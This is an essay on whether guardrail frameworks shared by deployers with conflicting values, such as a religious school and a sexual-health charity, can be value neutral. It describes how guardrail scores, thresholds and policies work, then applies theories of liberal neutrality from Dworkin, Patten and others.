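# Can AI guardrails shared by deployers with conflicting values be value neutral?

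## What is a shared guardrail framework, and what is it made of?

A guardrail is software that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI system and labels, blocks or changes it. It is separate from the AI model that writes the answers. In *Position*, Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) define it as an algorithm that takes a language model's inputs or outputs and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. A guardrail framework is a reusable set of guardrail parts that many organisations adopt and configure for themselves.

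A toolmaker is the organisation that builds and publishes a framework. A deployer is an organisation that runs an AI product for other people and configures its guardrails, usually to enforce a content policy. A content policy is the deployer's written rules on what the product may say or be used for. The end user is the person typing into the product, who does not configure the guardrails and may notice them only when the product refuses a request without explanation.

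Suppose a religious school's tutoring app and a sexual-health charity's helpline chatbot use the same guardrail framework, and someone asks each of them how to use a condom. The school believes that parents should teach their children about sex, so its content policy requires the app to decline and suggest that the student ask a parent. The charity believes that anyone who asks should get an accurate answer straight away, because a refusal could lead to an infection or an unwanted pregnancy. Both care about the person asking, but they disagree about what is good for that person. A toolmaker that serves both would like to be able to tell them that its framework is neutral between them.

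### Why organisations share these tools

Deployers share guardrails mostly because building them is expensive. Givens, Ruane and Bhatia, in *CDT Celebrates the Launch of the Open Source Tooling Initiative ROOST*, point out that safety tools take time and technical expertise, which small and non-profit platforms in particular may lack. Duplicated work adds to the expense. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, report on a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners, who found that developers of safety tools kept building the same things in versions that often did not work together. The problem is worst for deployers of open models, since most companies that sell access to a closed model include some filtering with it.

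ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that came out of this complaint, launched in Paris in February 2025 with money from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, as Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* reported. It now maintains Osprey, a rules engine for detecting abuse; Coop, a console where human reviewers handle flagged content; and a collection of openly available safety models. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users of Osprey. The evidence on savings is thin. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* cites one unnamed adopter, with tens of millions of users, that estimates a 95% cut in its yearly spending on safety tools.

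Mozilla.ai, a company in the Mozilla group, maintains a different kind of framework called any-guardrail. Its developers noticed that nearly every guardrail model needs its own code to prepare the text and interpret the result. *Introducing any-guardrail* so presents a common interface that lets a deployer swap one guardrail for another by changing a name. The current catalogue, *Guardrails*, has 40 entries. Some are classifiers with a built-in list of harms, and others apply the policy or criteria the deployer supplies.

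Mozilla.ai wrote the interface, but other organisations trained most of the models behind it. ROOST also distributes models from Mistral, OpenAI and Roblox. So "the toolmaker" is often several organisations, and a deployer may inherit a decision from one it has never dealt with.

### One message, step by step

Here is what happens when someone sends the condom question to the charity's helpline, assuming a guardrail that checks both directions and returns scores.

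1. **Input check.** The charity's software sends the message to the guardrail before the chatbot receives it.
2. **Category.** The guardrail compares the message with one or more categories, such as sexual content or self-harm.
3. **Score.** For each category it returns a number, commonly between 0 and 1. A higher number means a more confident match.
4. **Threshold.** The software compares the score with a cut-off. Above the threshold, the message counts as a violation.
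5. **Action.** If there is no violation, the message goes on to the chatbot. If there is one, the software might block the message, show a stock reply or pass the case to a human reviewer.
6. **Output check.** The chatbot drafts an answer and the guardrail runs again, this time on the draft. Clear instructions for using a condom contain more anatomical detail than the question did, so an exchange can pass the first check and fail this one.

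Shieldstral, a small guardrail model that the French company Mistral released in summer 2026, is a good place to see where the score comes from. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, build every check from three pieces of text: an instruction that gives the context and how strict to be, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the content itself. The model then computes one raw value for the answer "yes" and another for "no", and converts the pair into a score:

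*s* = exp(*z*_yes) / (exp(*z*_yes) + exp(*z*_no))

The score *s* depends only on the gap between the two values. It is 0.5 when they are equal and about 0.69 when "yes" leads by 0.8. At the threshold of 0.5 that Calvi and colleagues use in their tests, a score of 0.69 counts as a violation. A deployer who raises the threshold to 0.8 lets the same message through without changing the model. The score measures how strongly the model favours "yes" as the answer to the question, not how harmful the content is.

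Lowering a guardrail's threshold produces more false positives, where the guardrail flags acceptable content, and raising it produces more false negatives, where the guardrail misses a violation. As François and colleagues note, deployers can adjust the threshold to balance the two, but the right balance depends on which mistake they mind more. The worse error for the charity is probably blocking an answer that someone needed, while for the school it is letting an explicit answer reach a twelve-year-old.

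### The parts, and who sets them

The steps above use nearly all of a framework's primitives, the basic parts it offers for writing rules. Who controls each primitive depends on whether the guardrail comes with a fixed taxonomy or takes a run-time policy. A fixed taxonomy is a set list of content categories the guardrail can recognise. A run-time policy is a written policy that the deployer supplies with each check and can change without retraining anything.

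| Primitive | What it settles | With a fixed taxonomy | With a run-time policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Which kinds of content the guardrail can flag | Toolmaker | Deployer |
| Definition | What falls inside a category | Toolmaker, through labelled training examples | Deployer writes it; the toolmaker's training affects how the model applies it |
| Unit of analysis | What each check examines: a message, an answer, the two together, a whole conversation | Toolmaker sets the options; deployer picks | The same, though the deployer's wording can shift the focus |
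| Score | How strongly the content matches | Toolmaker, through training | Toolmaker's training, together with the deployer's wording |
| Threshold | How high a score counts as a violation | Toolmaker often suggests a default; deployer can usually move it | The same, if the guardrail returns a score |
| Action | What happens after a violation | Deployer | Deployer |

A framework may also contain fixed limits, restrictions set by the toolmaker that no deployer can switch off.

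Deployers have the most control over the action. According to Mozilla.ai's reference page *Types*, every guardrail in its framework returns a pass-or-fail verdict and can also include an explanation, a score, the categories involved, a suggested action and an altered version of the text. The deployer's own program determines what happens next. Deployers can't always adjust a threshold, because some guardrails return no score. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, returns only a verdict of violation or safe, according to its page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, so a deployer who finds it too strict has to rewrite the policy.

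Definitions deserve more attention than category names, because the same name can cover different content. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) collects the published definitions of 174 categories from 17 taxonomies and other safety frameworks. Two widely used services, OpenAI's and Microsoft's, each have a category called "sexual". OpenAI's covers content meant to arouse sexual excitement, while Microsoft's covers language about anatomical organs and genitals, romantic relationships and sexual acts. Going by the wording alone, the condom question falls under Microsoft's definition but not OpenAI's. The charity would do better with OpenAI's definition and the school with Microsoft's, but a deployer comparing feature lists would see only that both services have a "sexual" category.

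The unit of analysis is easier to overlook because it seems like a technical detail. In the same audit, 104 of the 174 categories describe a property of the model's output, 25 describe what the user intends, and only 15 describe the user's own situation or the effect on the user. The remaining 30 have no definition or one too vague to sort. A deployer worried mainly about the user's state will find far fewer relevant categories than one worried mainly about what the chatbot might say.

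### Two designs

To build a guardrail with a fixed taxonomy, the toolmaker first writes a policy. People then label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under it, and a model learns to tell the two apart. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that the model never receives the policy itself and has to infer it from the labels. To change the policy, the toolmaker has to retrain the model.

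The result is fast and cheap to run, and often more accurate. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform its own model that works from a written policy. But these classifiers cannot fit every deployer. Calvi and colleagues give the example of material that suits a cybersecurity research tool but could do serious harm on a mental-health platform. Most existing guardrails would give it the same label in both places. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) notes more generally that taxonomies differ across companies, products and even individual uses of a product.

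A guardrail with a run-time policy takes the content and the deployer's rules as input at each check. *SingGuard* (2026) describes one such model and writes the operation as *f*(*x*, *P*) → (*y*, *z*, *c*), where *x* is the content and *P* is the list of active rules. The model returns *y*, a verdict of safe or unsafe; *z*, an optional explanation; and *c*, the name of the rule the content broke. The school and the charity can send the same *x* with different *P* and get opposite verdicts, as each intends.

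This freedom creates work for deployers. Because the verdict depends on *P*, the model may label a risk as safe when no rule covers it. If the charity writes careful rules about sexual content but forgets self-harm, it may have no protection against self-harm content. ROOST's testing of Shieldstral also found that the model does better with detailed, explicit policies than with terse ones (Ponak, *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*). This favours deployers with staff who can write such policies.

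The boundary between the designs depends on how "adaptive" is defined. Dong and colleagues described the original Llama Guard, from Meta, as adaptable to categories that the user defines. Calvi and colleagues list its successor, Llama Guard 4, as not adaptive because they reserve the word for models whose makers meant the policy to change at run time. By that standard, five of the eleven guardrails in their comparison are adaptive, including Shieldstral. Still, the trend is toward models that take the deployer's own policy, as Ponak reports the vast majority of open safety models released in 2026 do.

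### Two claims about what the tool does

Many toolmakers would describe this as a simple division of labour in which they supply the tools and each deployer decides how to use them. OpenAI says, "The developer always decides what policy to use." When ROOST helped to release the same model, its *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* stressed that organisations did not have to adopt OpenAI's rules. Ponak calls the spread of run-time policies "pluralism at work", because the makers of a model no longer have to decide what counts as harmful on someone else's platform. Khan (2025), in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, likewise separates the shared software from the policy decisions, which each platform makes for itself.

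Much of this position is clearly true. The school and the charity can write opposite policies and run them on the same model. If the charity's chatbot then explains condoms and the school's tutor declines to, it would be strange to hold the toolmaker responsible for either answer.

The rival claim is that whoever designed the parts has already made some of the choices. A deployer with a fixed taxonomy picks from a list that someone else wrote, and the list has gaps. Egal and Taskin found no category in any of the 17 systems for a child who tells a chatbot that another person is hurting them. Child abuse appears as something the model must not depict or encourage, or that a user must not seek. A school or a helpline might consider such a disclosure the most important thing a child could type, but neither would find a ready-made setting for it.

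A run-time policy lets the deployer fill that gap in writing, but the model that applies the policy has already been trained on its developers' judgements about harm. To train Shieldstral, Calvi and colleagues built a taxonomy with 73 narrow categories of harm, and decided which kinds of training data called for a strict standard and which for a lenient one. Ponak, despite his enthusiasm, says it remains an open question how faithfully any such model follows the policy it receives rather than the "safety priors it learned in training". He adds that a model can do well on a safety test because its built-in judgement happens to match the tester's rules, and then fail when the rules differ from that judgement. The school faces this risk because it wants the guardrail to flag a polite, accurate, medically sensible answer, and a model that has learned to treat such answers as harmless may let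 some of them through despite the policy.

Defenders of the first claim can accept most of this and still reply that a missing category or an imperfectly obedient model is an engineering defect to fix and doesn't reflect any opinion about sex or childhood. Critics answer that someone had to decide which categories to include and which mistakes to tolerate, and that people with different values would have decided differently.

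## What would it mean for such a tool to be neutral?

Toolmakers and their critics can both be right because they use the word "neutral" for different things. The critics are talking about how the tool came about, and the toolmakers are talking about what deployers can do with it.

Political philosophers have argued over the same ambiguity since the 1970s, when discussing whether a government should be neutral among its citizens' conceptions of the good (their views of what makes a life or a way of living worthwhile). Most of the exact definitions they worked out also fit a toolmaker with little change, although a toolmaker isn't a government and may not owe neutrality to anyone.

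### What liberals wanted from neutrality

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin set out the idea of neutrality in The New York Review of Books in January 1983, when the preacher Jerry Falwell and his allies wanted American criminal law to enforce their views on sex, religion and family life. He argued that government must leave people free to live as they think best so long as they don't harm others, and that nobody may defend a law by claiming that a life with pornography or homosexual relationships in it is better or worse than a more conventional one. Dworkin did not think that all lives are equally good, but he held that even if one way of life is better than another, that gives the state no reason to favour the people who live it.

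Bruce Ackerman, the law professor whose book Dworkin was criticising, had put this as a rule that a person with power may not rely on any reason that requires him to claim that his conception of the good is better than a fellow citizen's, or that he is intrinsically superior to anyone. *Against hands-on neutrality* (De Vries, 2020) lists Charles Larmore and John Rawls among the early defenders of neutrality, and they belong to the same tradition. That tradition is usually read as requiring the state to have justifications that people with different conceptions of the good could accept on reflection.

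State neutrality was attractive partly because liberal states had already learned to tolerate rival churches. Arneson (2003), in *Liberal neutrality on the good*, explains that neutralists wanted to extend religious tolerance to every dispute about how to live. They also wanted an answer for citizens who ask why they should obey a government run by people who live differently. Rudisill, in *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill*, finds that for both Rawls and John Stuart Mill, neutrality is a crucial part of a state's claim to legitimacy. Rawls, in *Justice As Fairness* (1985), also applied toleration "to philosophy itself", so that the public idea of justice would depend as little as possible on any disputed philosophical or religious doctrine.

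Dworkin himself favored neutrality because he thought that enforcing even the best theory of how to live fails to treat people with equal respect. Ackerman had tried to start from neutrality and derive equality from it. Dworkin thought this left liberals with a poor answer to Falwell, because without equality to appeal to, they would probably fall back on saying that values are merely subjective. But people should choose their own ideals precisely because the choice matters so much.

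Liberal neutrality also applies only to questions about the good life, not to questions of justice. Dworkin makes the point with one of Ackerman's examples, in which colonists on a new planet start with equal shares and one of them builds his into a fortune. Ackerman thought that neutrality forbids him to leave the fortune to his son. But the father can say that he has a right to dispose of what he fairly earned. This defense does not claim that his life is better than anyone else's, so anyone who wants to stop him has to argue about justice.

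The school and the charity disagree about whether sex before marriage can be part of a good life, which is a question about the good. They also disagree about whether a fourteen-year-old is entitled to accurate health information over her parents' objections, which is a question about justice. A toolmaker could take a side on the second question without breaking Dworkin's rule. In practice the two questions are hard to separate, since people's views about sex affect what they think a fourteen-year-old is entitled to know.

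### Intentions, policies and effects

Philosophers used to recognise two main kinds of neutrality, one concerning a government's intentions and the other the effects of its actions. In *Liberal Neutrality*, the political theorist Alan Patten adds another. He describes a state as acting with intentions *I* when it adopts a policy *P* that it can expect to have effects *E*. We can look for bias in the policy, in its expected effects, and in two places within the intentions.

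- *Neutrality of aim*: the state does not adopt a policy in order to make a particular conception of the good more or less successful.
- *Neutrality of justification*: the state's basic reason for a policy does not depend on judging one conception of the good better or worse than another.
- *Neutrality of effects*: compared with a suitable baseline, the state's policies do not make one conception of the good more successful than its rivals, unless the state offsets the difference.
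- *Neutrality of treatment*: the state's policies accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally.

Aim and justification usually go together, but not always. A toolmaker might try to make religious schooling flourish only because religious schools pay well. The toolmaker would then have a partisan aim with a commercial justification.

Patten's main example shows why a neutral aim and justification are not enough. Suppose that legislators want people to respect the government. They don't know whether the majority's religion is true, but they make it the official religion because they expect this to make the state look more legitimate and so more effective. Their aim is a more effective state, and their justification is that such a state does more good. Neither depends on a judgement about religion, so the legislators count as neutral in both respects. Yet they have clearly departed from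 neutrality by giving one church a status that they deny to all the others.

Similarly, a guardrail toolmaker with no opinion about sex could easily build its only "sexual" category around the charity's definition because most of its customers want that one.

Lister (2015), in *Neutrality as a Basis for Minority Cultural Rights*, is less troubled by the official church. He sees no puzzle in a neutral justification leading to unequal results, if the reasons that all citizens can share favour the church on balance. Patten (2015), in *Equal Recognition*, replies that people would then need another word to distinguish a state that favours certain religions from one that tries not to. That seems right, because the school wants to know whether the tool favours the charity, and it can't learn that from the toolmaker's good intentions.

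Neutrality of effects, which is judged by results, rules out an official religion because such a religion tends to do better at the expense of the others. But it also rules out nearly everything else. Patten measures the success of a conception of the good by how many adherents it has and how easily they can live by it. Basic liberties make dull ways of life less popular than they would be if people couldn't leave them, and a fair distribution of income makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Dworkin adds that some ways of living need a legally enforced moral orthodoxy, and these can hardly exist in a liberal society.

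Rawls gave up on neutrality of effects because, as Dai and Xiao (2025) summarise him in *Embracing Contradiction*, educational institutions inevitably tilt the social climate and trying to counteract this is futile. They report that Joseph Raz, a leading critic of neutrality, similarly thought that any serious political morality affects which ideals prosper, though he allowed that neutrality can be a matter of degree. A toolmaker faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If its tool makes frank sexual-health chatbots cheap to run, there will be more of them, and over the years perhaps more people who think frankness about sex is normal. Nobody could trace that influence with confidence, let alone offset it.

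Patten's solution is to compare what the state puts in. He imagines a philanthropist funding two worthy projects, who could give each the amount that would make them equally successful or give both the same amount. Neutrality of treatment is like giving both the same amount. A state that taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in its rival at 25% treats them unequally, even if the difference changes nobody's habits. A town that opens a field to any team sport treats softball and cricket equally, even if softball players use it constantly and there are never enough cricketers for a match.

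Patten describes three ways a state can accommodate people equally. Under *privatisation*, it stays out of the matter and lets general rules and markets settle it, as it does when it separates itself from the churches. Under *generic entanglement*, it supplies things that almost everybody needs, such as a fire service that protects a synagogue and every other building in town. Under *evenhandedness*, it helps each group in its own way, with a skateboard park for some and a swimming pool for others. Toolmakers have rough equivalents. They can leave the rules to the deployer through run-time policies, provide a common interface that is useful to almost anyone, or build two "sexual" categories, one for the school and one for the charity.

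### Better off than what?

An effect is the difference between what happens and what would have happened otherwise, so testing neutrality of effects requires choosing a baseline. Lister points out that every policy has unequal effects compared with some alternative. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Robert Nozick, a law against rape affects men and women differently compared with having no law, but this is no objection to the law, because it has an independent justification. So "no policy at all" doesn't work as a general baseline.

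The choice can reverse whether a guardrail counts as neutral. Suppose that without one, the underlying chatbot answers every question about condoms, so the charity gets what it wants every time and the school never does. Each then installs and configures the same guardrail. The school's app now declines 70 of 100 such questions. The charity uses the guardrail mainly to catch abuse, and it wrongly blocks 5 answers in 100.

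| Baseline | School | Charity | Which side the guardrail favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 70 better | 5 worse | School |
| Each content policy perfectly enforced | 30 short | 5 short | Charity |

The figures are invented, but real ones would raise the same problem, because choosing a baseline involves taking a view about what deployers are entitled to. Someone who sees filtering as interference with free enquiry will naturally start from having no guardrail, while someone who thinks an organisation may decide what its own product says will start from perfect enforcement.

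Neutrality of treatment doesn't entirely avoid this problem, because Patten also judges equal accommodation from a baseline. De Vries describes that baseline as a society with basic liberties and a fair distribution of goods. People who hate democracy can't complain that democratic institutions fail to accommodate them, because those institutions are part of the baseline. Lister suspects that neutrality of treatment is really neutrality of effects with a well-chosen baseline. This doesn't trouble Patten, who replies that he would then have identified and named the one version of neutrality of effects that escapes the usual objections.

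Lister's harder question is how to measure equal accommodation. A government could try to stay equally far from each group's ideal set of policies, but some groups' ideal is to abolish other people's rights, and a government shouldn't compromise with them on that. Giving each group the same amount doesn't always treat them equally either. A donor who gives the same sum to a rich school and to a poor one that struggles to raise money may not be treating their pupils as equals. Lister concludes that measuring equal treatment requires a theory of justice.

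His example has a close parallel among deployers, since an organisation with policy writers on staff gets more out of the same tool. Patten's principle concerns conceptions of the good, so whether this is a failure of neutrality depends on which organisations lose out. If small religious schools and small secular helplines struggle equally, the tool may be unfair to small organisations, but it doesn't favour one view of sex over another.

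### Neutrality with a non-neutral foundation

If measuring neutrality already requires a theory of justice, the idea of neutrality may seem to fail. Thomas Nagel raised an early version of this worry about Rawls, who had imagined people in an "original position" choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which conception of the good they hold. *Neutrality* (2015), an entry in a Cambridge reference work on Rawls, notes that many readers take the veil as a commitment to neutrality. This reading is understandable, since people can't rig the rules in favour of a way of life they don't know they have.

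Nagel objected in 1973 that the original position presupposes a liberal, individualistic view. On that view, the best anyone can hope for is to follow their own path undisturbed while respecting other people's rights. Someone who thinks a good life needs a whole community with a shared faith has little reason to accept principles chosen on those terms.

Patten accepts that this kind of criticism is a problem for what he calls an "upstream" conception of neutrality, which treats it as a master principle, a standpoint free of particular values from which all the other principles are supposed to follow. His own conception is "downstream". He begins with values he admits are not neutral and argues that they give the state a reason to be neutral about certain things. A state can be neutral for partisan reasons. For example, the United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway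 just to keep the friendship of Sweden, which is also staying out. Nagel's objection doesn't apply to a downstream view, because people who hold one don't claim to start from a standpoint free of particular values.

Some people will still suspect the foundation. In *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, Nagel describes the suspicion that liberal pleas for tolerance disguise a campaign "against religion and in favor of sex, roughly". The school might suspect its guardrail supplier of something similar. Nagel begins his reply by pointing out that liberals try to justify sexual tolerance to people who believe that sex outside marriage is sinful, and religious tolerance to the devout as well as to sceptics.

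The distinction changes what critics of a toolmaker have to prove. A company that says its framework contains no values is making the upstream claim, and a single value-laden definition refutes it. A company could say instead that organisations should run their own products according to their own beliefs, and that it therefore tries to accommodate them equally. That is a value, and a fairly liberal one, but pointing it out doesn't show that the company treats deployers unequally. Critics would need evidence of that from the framework itself.

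### Who is covered, and what can outweigh it

Patten bases his account on what he calls a fair opportunity for self-determination, meaning a fair chance for people to live by their own conception of the good. He argues for it using examples of small unfairnesses. Suppose a town spends public money on an expensive lacrosse ground and nothing on other pastimes. Officials might point out that anybody can take up lacrosse and use the ground. People who dislike lacrosse would still have a complaint, because the town has taken money they could have spent on their own interests and used it for someone else's. A special tax on lacrosse would be unfair to the players for the same reason. A toolmaker that defends itself by saying every deployer gets the same download is reasoning like those officials. Fairness depends on whether the download is useful to a deployer with the school's beliefs.

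Because neutrality rests on self-determination, it doesn't extend to people who would deny self-determination to others. Patten argues that such people would contradict themselves if they demanded a fair chance to live as they wish through policies that deny everyone else that chance. He also excludes from neutrality what he calls worthless conceptions of the good, which are so bad that people are better off failing at them even if they find nothing to replace them.

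A sect would fall outside if it forbade its members to leave and wanted a guardrail to hide helpline numbers from them. The charity clearly falls inside, and the school probably does. Someone could object that the school is restricting its pupils' self-determination as well as exercising its own, and this objection gets stronger as the pupils get older.

For those it covers, Patten's duty is *pro tanto*, meaning that it gives them a real reason to be neutral but stronger reasons can outweigh it. How easily they outweigh it depends on how much the unequal policy damages people's chance to live by their own values, how important its purpose is, and whether the state could achieve that purpose more neutrally. A modest subsidy that saved opera from extinction might be acceptable because it would cost each taxpayer very little, though Patten insists that it would still be slightly unfair to people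 who don't care for opera. He thinks the reason to be neutral is strongest in areas such as religion, sexuality and family, where people may feel that giving way would betray an obligation. A guardrail on sexual content in a religious school involves religion, sexuality and family.

Perfectionists would allow many more exceptions. They hold that some activities and relationships are good in themselves, not because anyone wants them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) explains. In politics, they think an institution may promote such things even when people disagree about them.

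### Objections to equal treatment

De Vries makes the most practical objection. If a town of 25,000 people builds a skateboard park for $360,000 and 1,000 residents skate, the town has spent $360 on each skater. Spending as much on each of the 14,000 residents who play other sports would cost about $5 million. Spending the same on most of those who care more about art or worship than sport would add over $3 million.

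If the town compensated only the people who play sports, residents who hate sport would have to pay for tennis courts on top of the skateboard park. De Vries thinks this fails to respect them as equals. The objection is awkward for Patten because the lacrosse-haters in his own example have a very similar complaint.

Cost matters less with software, because an extra deployer can use an existing category for almost nothing, while an extra squash player needs time on a court. Somebody still has to pay for the labelled examples and the testing, and if the toolmaker charges for its framework, a bank whose chatbot never discusses sex will pay a share. If that is unfair to the bank, the toolmaker can opt for privatisation, which means supplying the means of writing rules and leaving the rules themselves to the organisations that want them. De Vries argues that states often lack this option, since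 a government has to work in some language and choose some day of rest. A toolmaker has it more often, but not always, because a guardrail model has to learn from some set of examples.

De Vries also doubts that Patten's examples are persuasive because of neutrality. A prison service that hires Christian chaplains should hire imams and rabbis too, but on this account the reason is that a service meant to give prisoners spiritual support does its job badly if it supports only the Christians. By the same reasoning, a toolmaker that wants a lot of customers already has a good reason to serve both the school and the charity. But if forty small schools want a stricter definition and building it would cost more than they pay, the toolmaker has no business reason to build it, whereas neutrality would still give it some reason to.

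When two policies would serve the public equally well and the state can adopt only one, De Vries would hold a lottery weighted by how many people prefer each. If three million people preferred an art museum and one million an opera house, the museum would get a 75% chance. A toolmaker choosing a default threshold faces a slightly similar choice, but the stakes are lower when deployers can change the threshold themselves.

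A journal exchange about Patten's book, to which he replied in *Equal Citizenship, Neutrality, and Democracy* (2017), raised more theoretical objections. One is that neutrality of treatment overlooks bad reasons. A state might treat all religions identically because its leaders believe that God demands it, and it would still be acting on a religious doctrine that many citizens reject. The obvious reply is to check the justification as well as the treatment. But a policy can pass one test and fail the other, and then someone has to decide which matters more.

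Another contributor proposed judging a state's neutrality by its dispositions. On this view, a state breaks neutrality if it would treat people with different conceptions of the good differently in relevantly similar situations. Unlike Patten's principle, this lets a state do more for a struggling minority, provided it would do as much for anyone else in the same position. For guardrails, it suggests asking whether the toolmaker would have built the school's definition if religious schools had been the bigger market. But the test doesn't count Patten's official church as a breach of neutrality, because the legislators would have established whichever religion was in the majority. That disposition would leave members of minority religions no better off.

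A third critic thought that Patten builds the limits on people's claims into the idea of fairness, where they are hard to see. The critic thought it would be clearer to say what self-determination requires, and then how much of it others have a duty to provide. This is good advice for anyone judging a guardrail. Cost may well excuse a toolmaker for accommodating the school less than the charity, but whoever judges the guardrail should record that difference before considering the excuse.

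### Four tests for a guardrail

We can turn the four conceptions into tests by replacing the state with the toolmaker, and the policy *P* with some part of the framework, such as a category, definition, default threshold or fixed limit.

- *Aim test*: the toolmaker passes if it did not design the part in order to help or hinder a way of life. It fails if, for example, it sets a default in the hope that teenagers will grow up less embarrassed about sex.
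- *Justification test*: the toolmaker passes if its basic reason for the part would still stand after removing every judgement about which way of life is better. "Our customers asked for it" passes, and "chastity is outdated" fails.
- *Effects test*: the toolmaker first states a baseline. It passes if the part leaves the school's and the charity's ways of life equally successful compared with that baseline, or if it offsets the difference.
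- *Treatment test*: the toolmaker passes if the school and the charity can each express and enforce their own content policy with comparable parts and comparable effort. It fails if one of them gets a ready-made category that works and the other has to struggle with a workaround.

Four imaginary toolmakers show how the results can differ. For the effects test, the baseline is the situation before the framework came out, and popularity counts as part of success.

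| What the toolmaker does | Aim | Justification | Effects | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers only the charity's definition of "sexual", because most customers want it | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Offers only the school's definition, to help religious schools grow, because they pay best | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Supports both equally well because its founders believe God requires it, and both gain equally | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
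| Supports both equally well to win more customers, and frank chatbots become far more popular | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The tool that offers only the charity's definition is like the official church, and offering only one definition is probably the most common way for a well-meaning company to go wrong. The tool whose frank chatbots become popular is like the softball field. Most people would call that tool neutral, which is a good reason not to treat the effects test as decisive.

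Outsiders will struggle to apply the aim and justification tests because they seldom know a company's real reasons. Patten's wording permits a weaker version, which requires only that plausible and weighty neutral reasons *could* support the choice. That is easier to check but also very easy to pass, since a company can nearly always find a commercial reason for what it does.

The treatment test depends less on what anyone was thinking. The school should be able to get the guardrail to flag a polite, accurate explanation of condoms about as easily as the charity can get it to allow the same explanation. The guardrail should also apply both instructions about equally well, which researchers can measure by comparing error rates under opposing policies.

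What "equally" means here is debatable. De Vries distinguishes theorists who want each group to receive resources of equal value from those who want each to benefit equally. For a guardrail, that could mean giving each policy the same amount of training and testing, or training until the policies work equally well. Equal performance seems the better standard, because deployers need a guardrail that works, regardless of how much labour went into it. The exception to this standard is a policy so vague that two careful people would apply it differently. The deployer is responsible for that vagueness, much as Patten holds people responsible for tastes that are hard to satisfy.

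A toolmaker whose tool fails a test doesn't always have to change it, because the deployer may fall outside the scope of neutrality or there may be a strong enough reason against the change. Suppose the school wants a definition that covers every mention of contraception. If building it would take a week, the toolmaker has little excuse for refusing. But if building it would make the guardrail worse, for every deployer, at catching adults who are grooming children, the toolmaker would be right to refuse. It could then no longer tell the school that the framework treats both deployers equally.

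## Does a toolmaker owe neutrality to anyone?

A Catholic publisher can print only Catholic books without wronging Methodists. If a toolmaker is like that publisher, it may build its framework around the charity's view of sex, and the school can choose another tool. Philosophers developed their accounts of neutrality for governments, which tax people, imprison them and are very hard to leave. Whether a toolmaker also has a duty to be neutral depends on which of these facts gives governments that duty.

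### Why governments might owe it

Arguments for neutrality usually start from coercion. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* (Mang, 2013) describes the philosopher Gerald Gaus's argument that nobody may coerce free and equal people without a justification they could accept. Political power always involves coercion, so Gaus requires that every rational and reflective citizen have a conclusive reason to accept each law. Almost no law meant to improve people's lives meets this standard. For example, everyone may value health, but some people think the pleasure of smoking is worth the damage, so they have no conclusive reason to accept an anti-smoking law. Even a voluntary class involves some coercion if taxes pay for it.

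A toolmaker offers a licence, which a deployer can refuse if it dislikes the terms. It doesn't tax or punish anybody. The guardrail does stop the school's pupils from getting an answer from the tutoring app, but declining to answer them isn't a threat, and the school installed the guardrail. Gaus's argument therefore gives a toolmaker in this position no duty to be neutral.

Citizens also find it hard to leave their country, because emigrating can mean giving up their jobs, friends and language. Deployers can switch guardrails easily through a common interface like Mozilla.ai's. They still have to retest their policies and choose their thresholds again, but that is much easier than emigrating. End users have less choice than deployers. A pupil can't replace the school's guardrail and can avoid it only by using another chatbot.

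Neutrality may also protect people's equal standing. Patten argues that when a state lets only opposite-sex couples marry, it treats gay people as less than full members of the community. Mandle (2008) heard Anthony Appiah make a related point in a talk that year and summarised it in *Liberal Neutrality Conference*. On Appiah's account, a state shouldn't disfavour people because they identify with a group. Some uniform rules inconvenience left-handed people, but nobody made those rules out of hostility to them. A ban on turbans would be wrong even if its purpose was to protect Sikhs from attackers.

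Customers aren't members of a company the way citizens are members of a state. A school that can't buy the definition it wants is more like a left-handed person in a shop that stocks only right-handed scissors. But companies can demean people too. If a toolmaker's "sexual" category flagged two men holding hands but not a man and a woman doing the same, it would insult gay people whether or not the toolmaker had any public role. Toolmakers therefore have a duty to respect people's equal standing, but this duty is narrower than neutrality because most gaps in a product don't demean anyone.

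Patten's own argument, about the lacrosse ground, relies on fairness. It draws partly on Rawls's idea of an "exchange branch" of government, through which citizens could buy optional public goods and each pay in proportion to the benefit they receive. A company that sells a guardrail already works much like an exchange branch, because only the organisations that want the product pay for it.

In a footnote, Patten adds that the fairness reason "does not apply in the same way to individuals". He is answering George Sher, a perfectionist who thinks governments may promote the good as legitimately as private people may. Presumably the difference is that a private person who supports opera spends her own money, while a government spends everyone's. A company falls between the two, but closer to the private person, because its investors and customers chose to give it their money.

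A non-profit toolmaker funded by donations resembles a government imagined by Richard Arneson, another critic of neutrality, which receives a windfall and uses it to subsidise opera at no cost to taxpayers. Patten thinks the subsidy might still burden people who love musicals, because musicals may become worse and more expensive if opera draws away some of their audience. Similarly, if the toolmaker gave away an excellent guardrail built on the charity's definition, it might ruin a small company that sold a stricter guardrail to religious schools. The schools would be worse off although nobody had taken their money. But businesses often lose customers to cheaper rivals, and few people think the rivals owe anyone compensation.

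### When a shared tool becomes more like a public institution

A small toolmaker in a crowded market therefore has no general duty of neutrality, but it gains one as deployers lose the ability to refuse its product.

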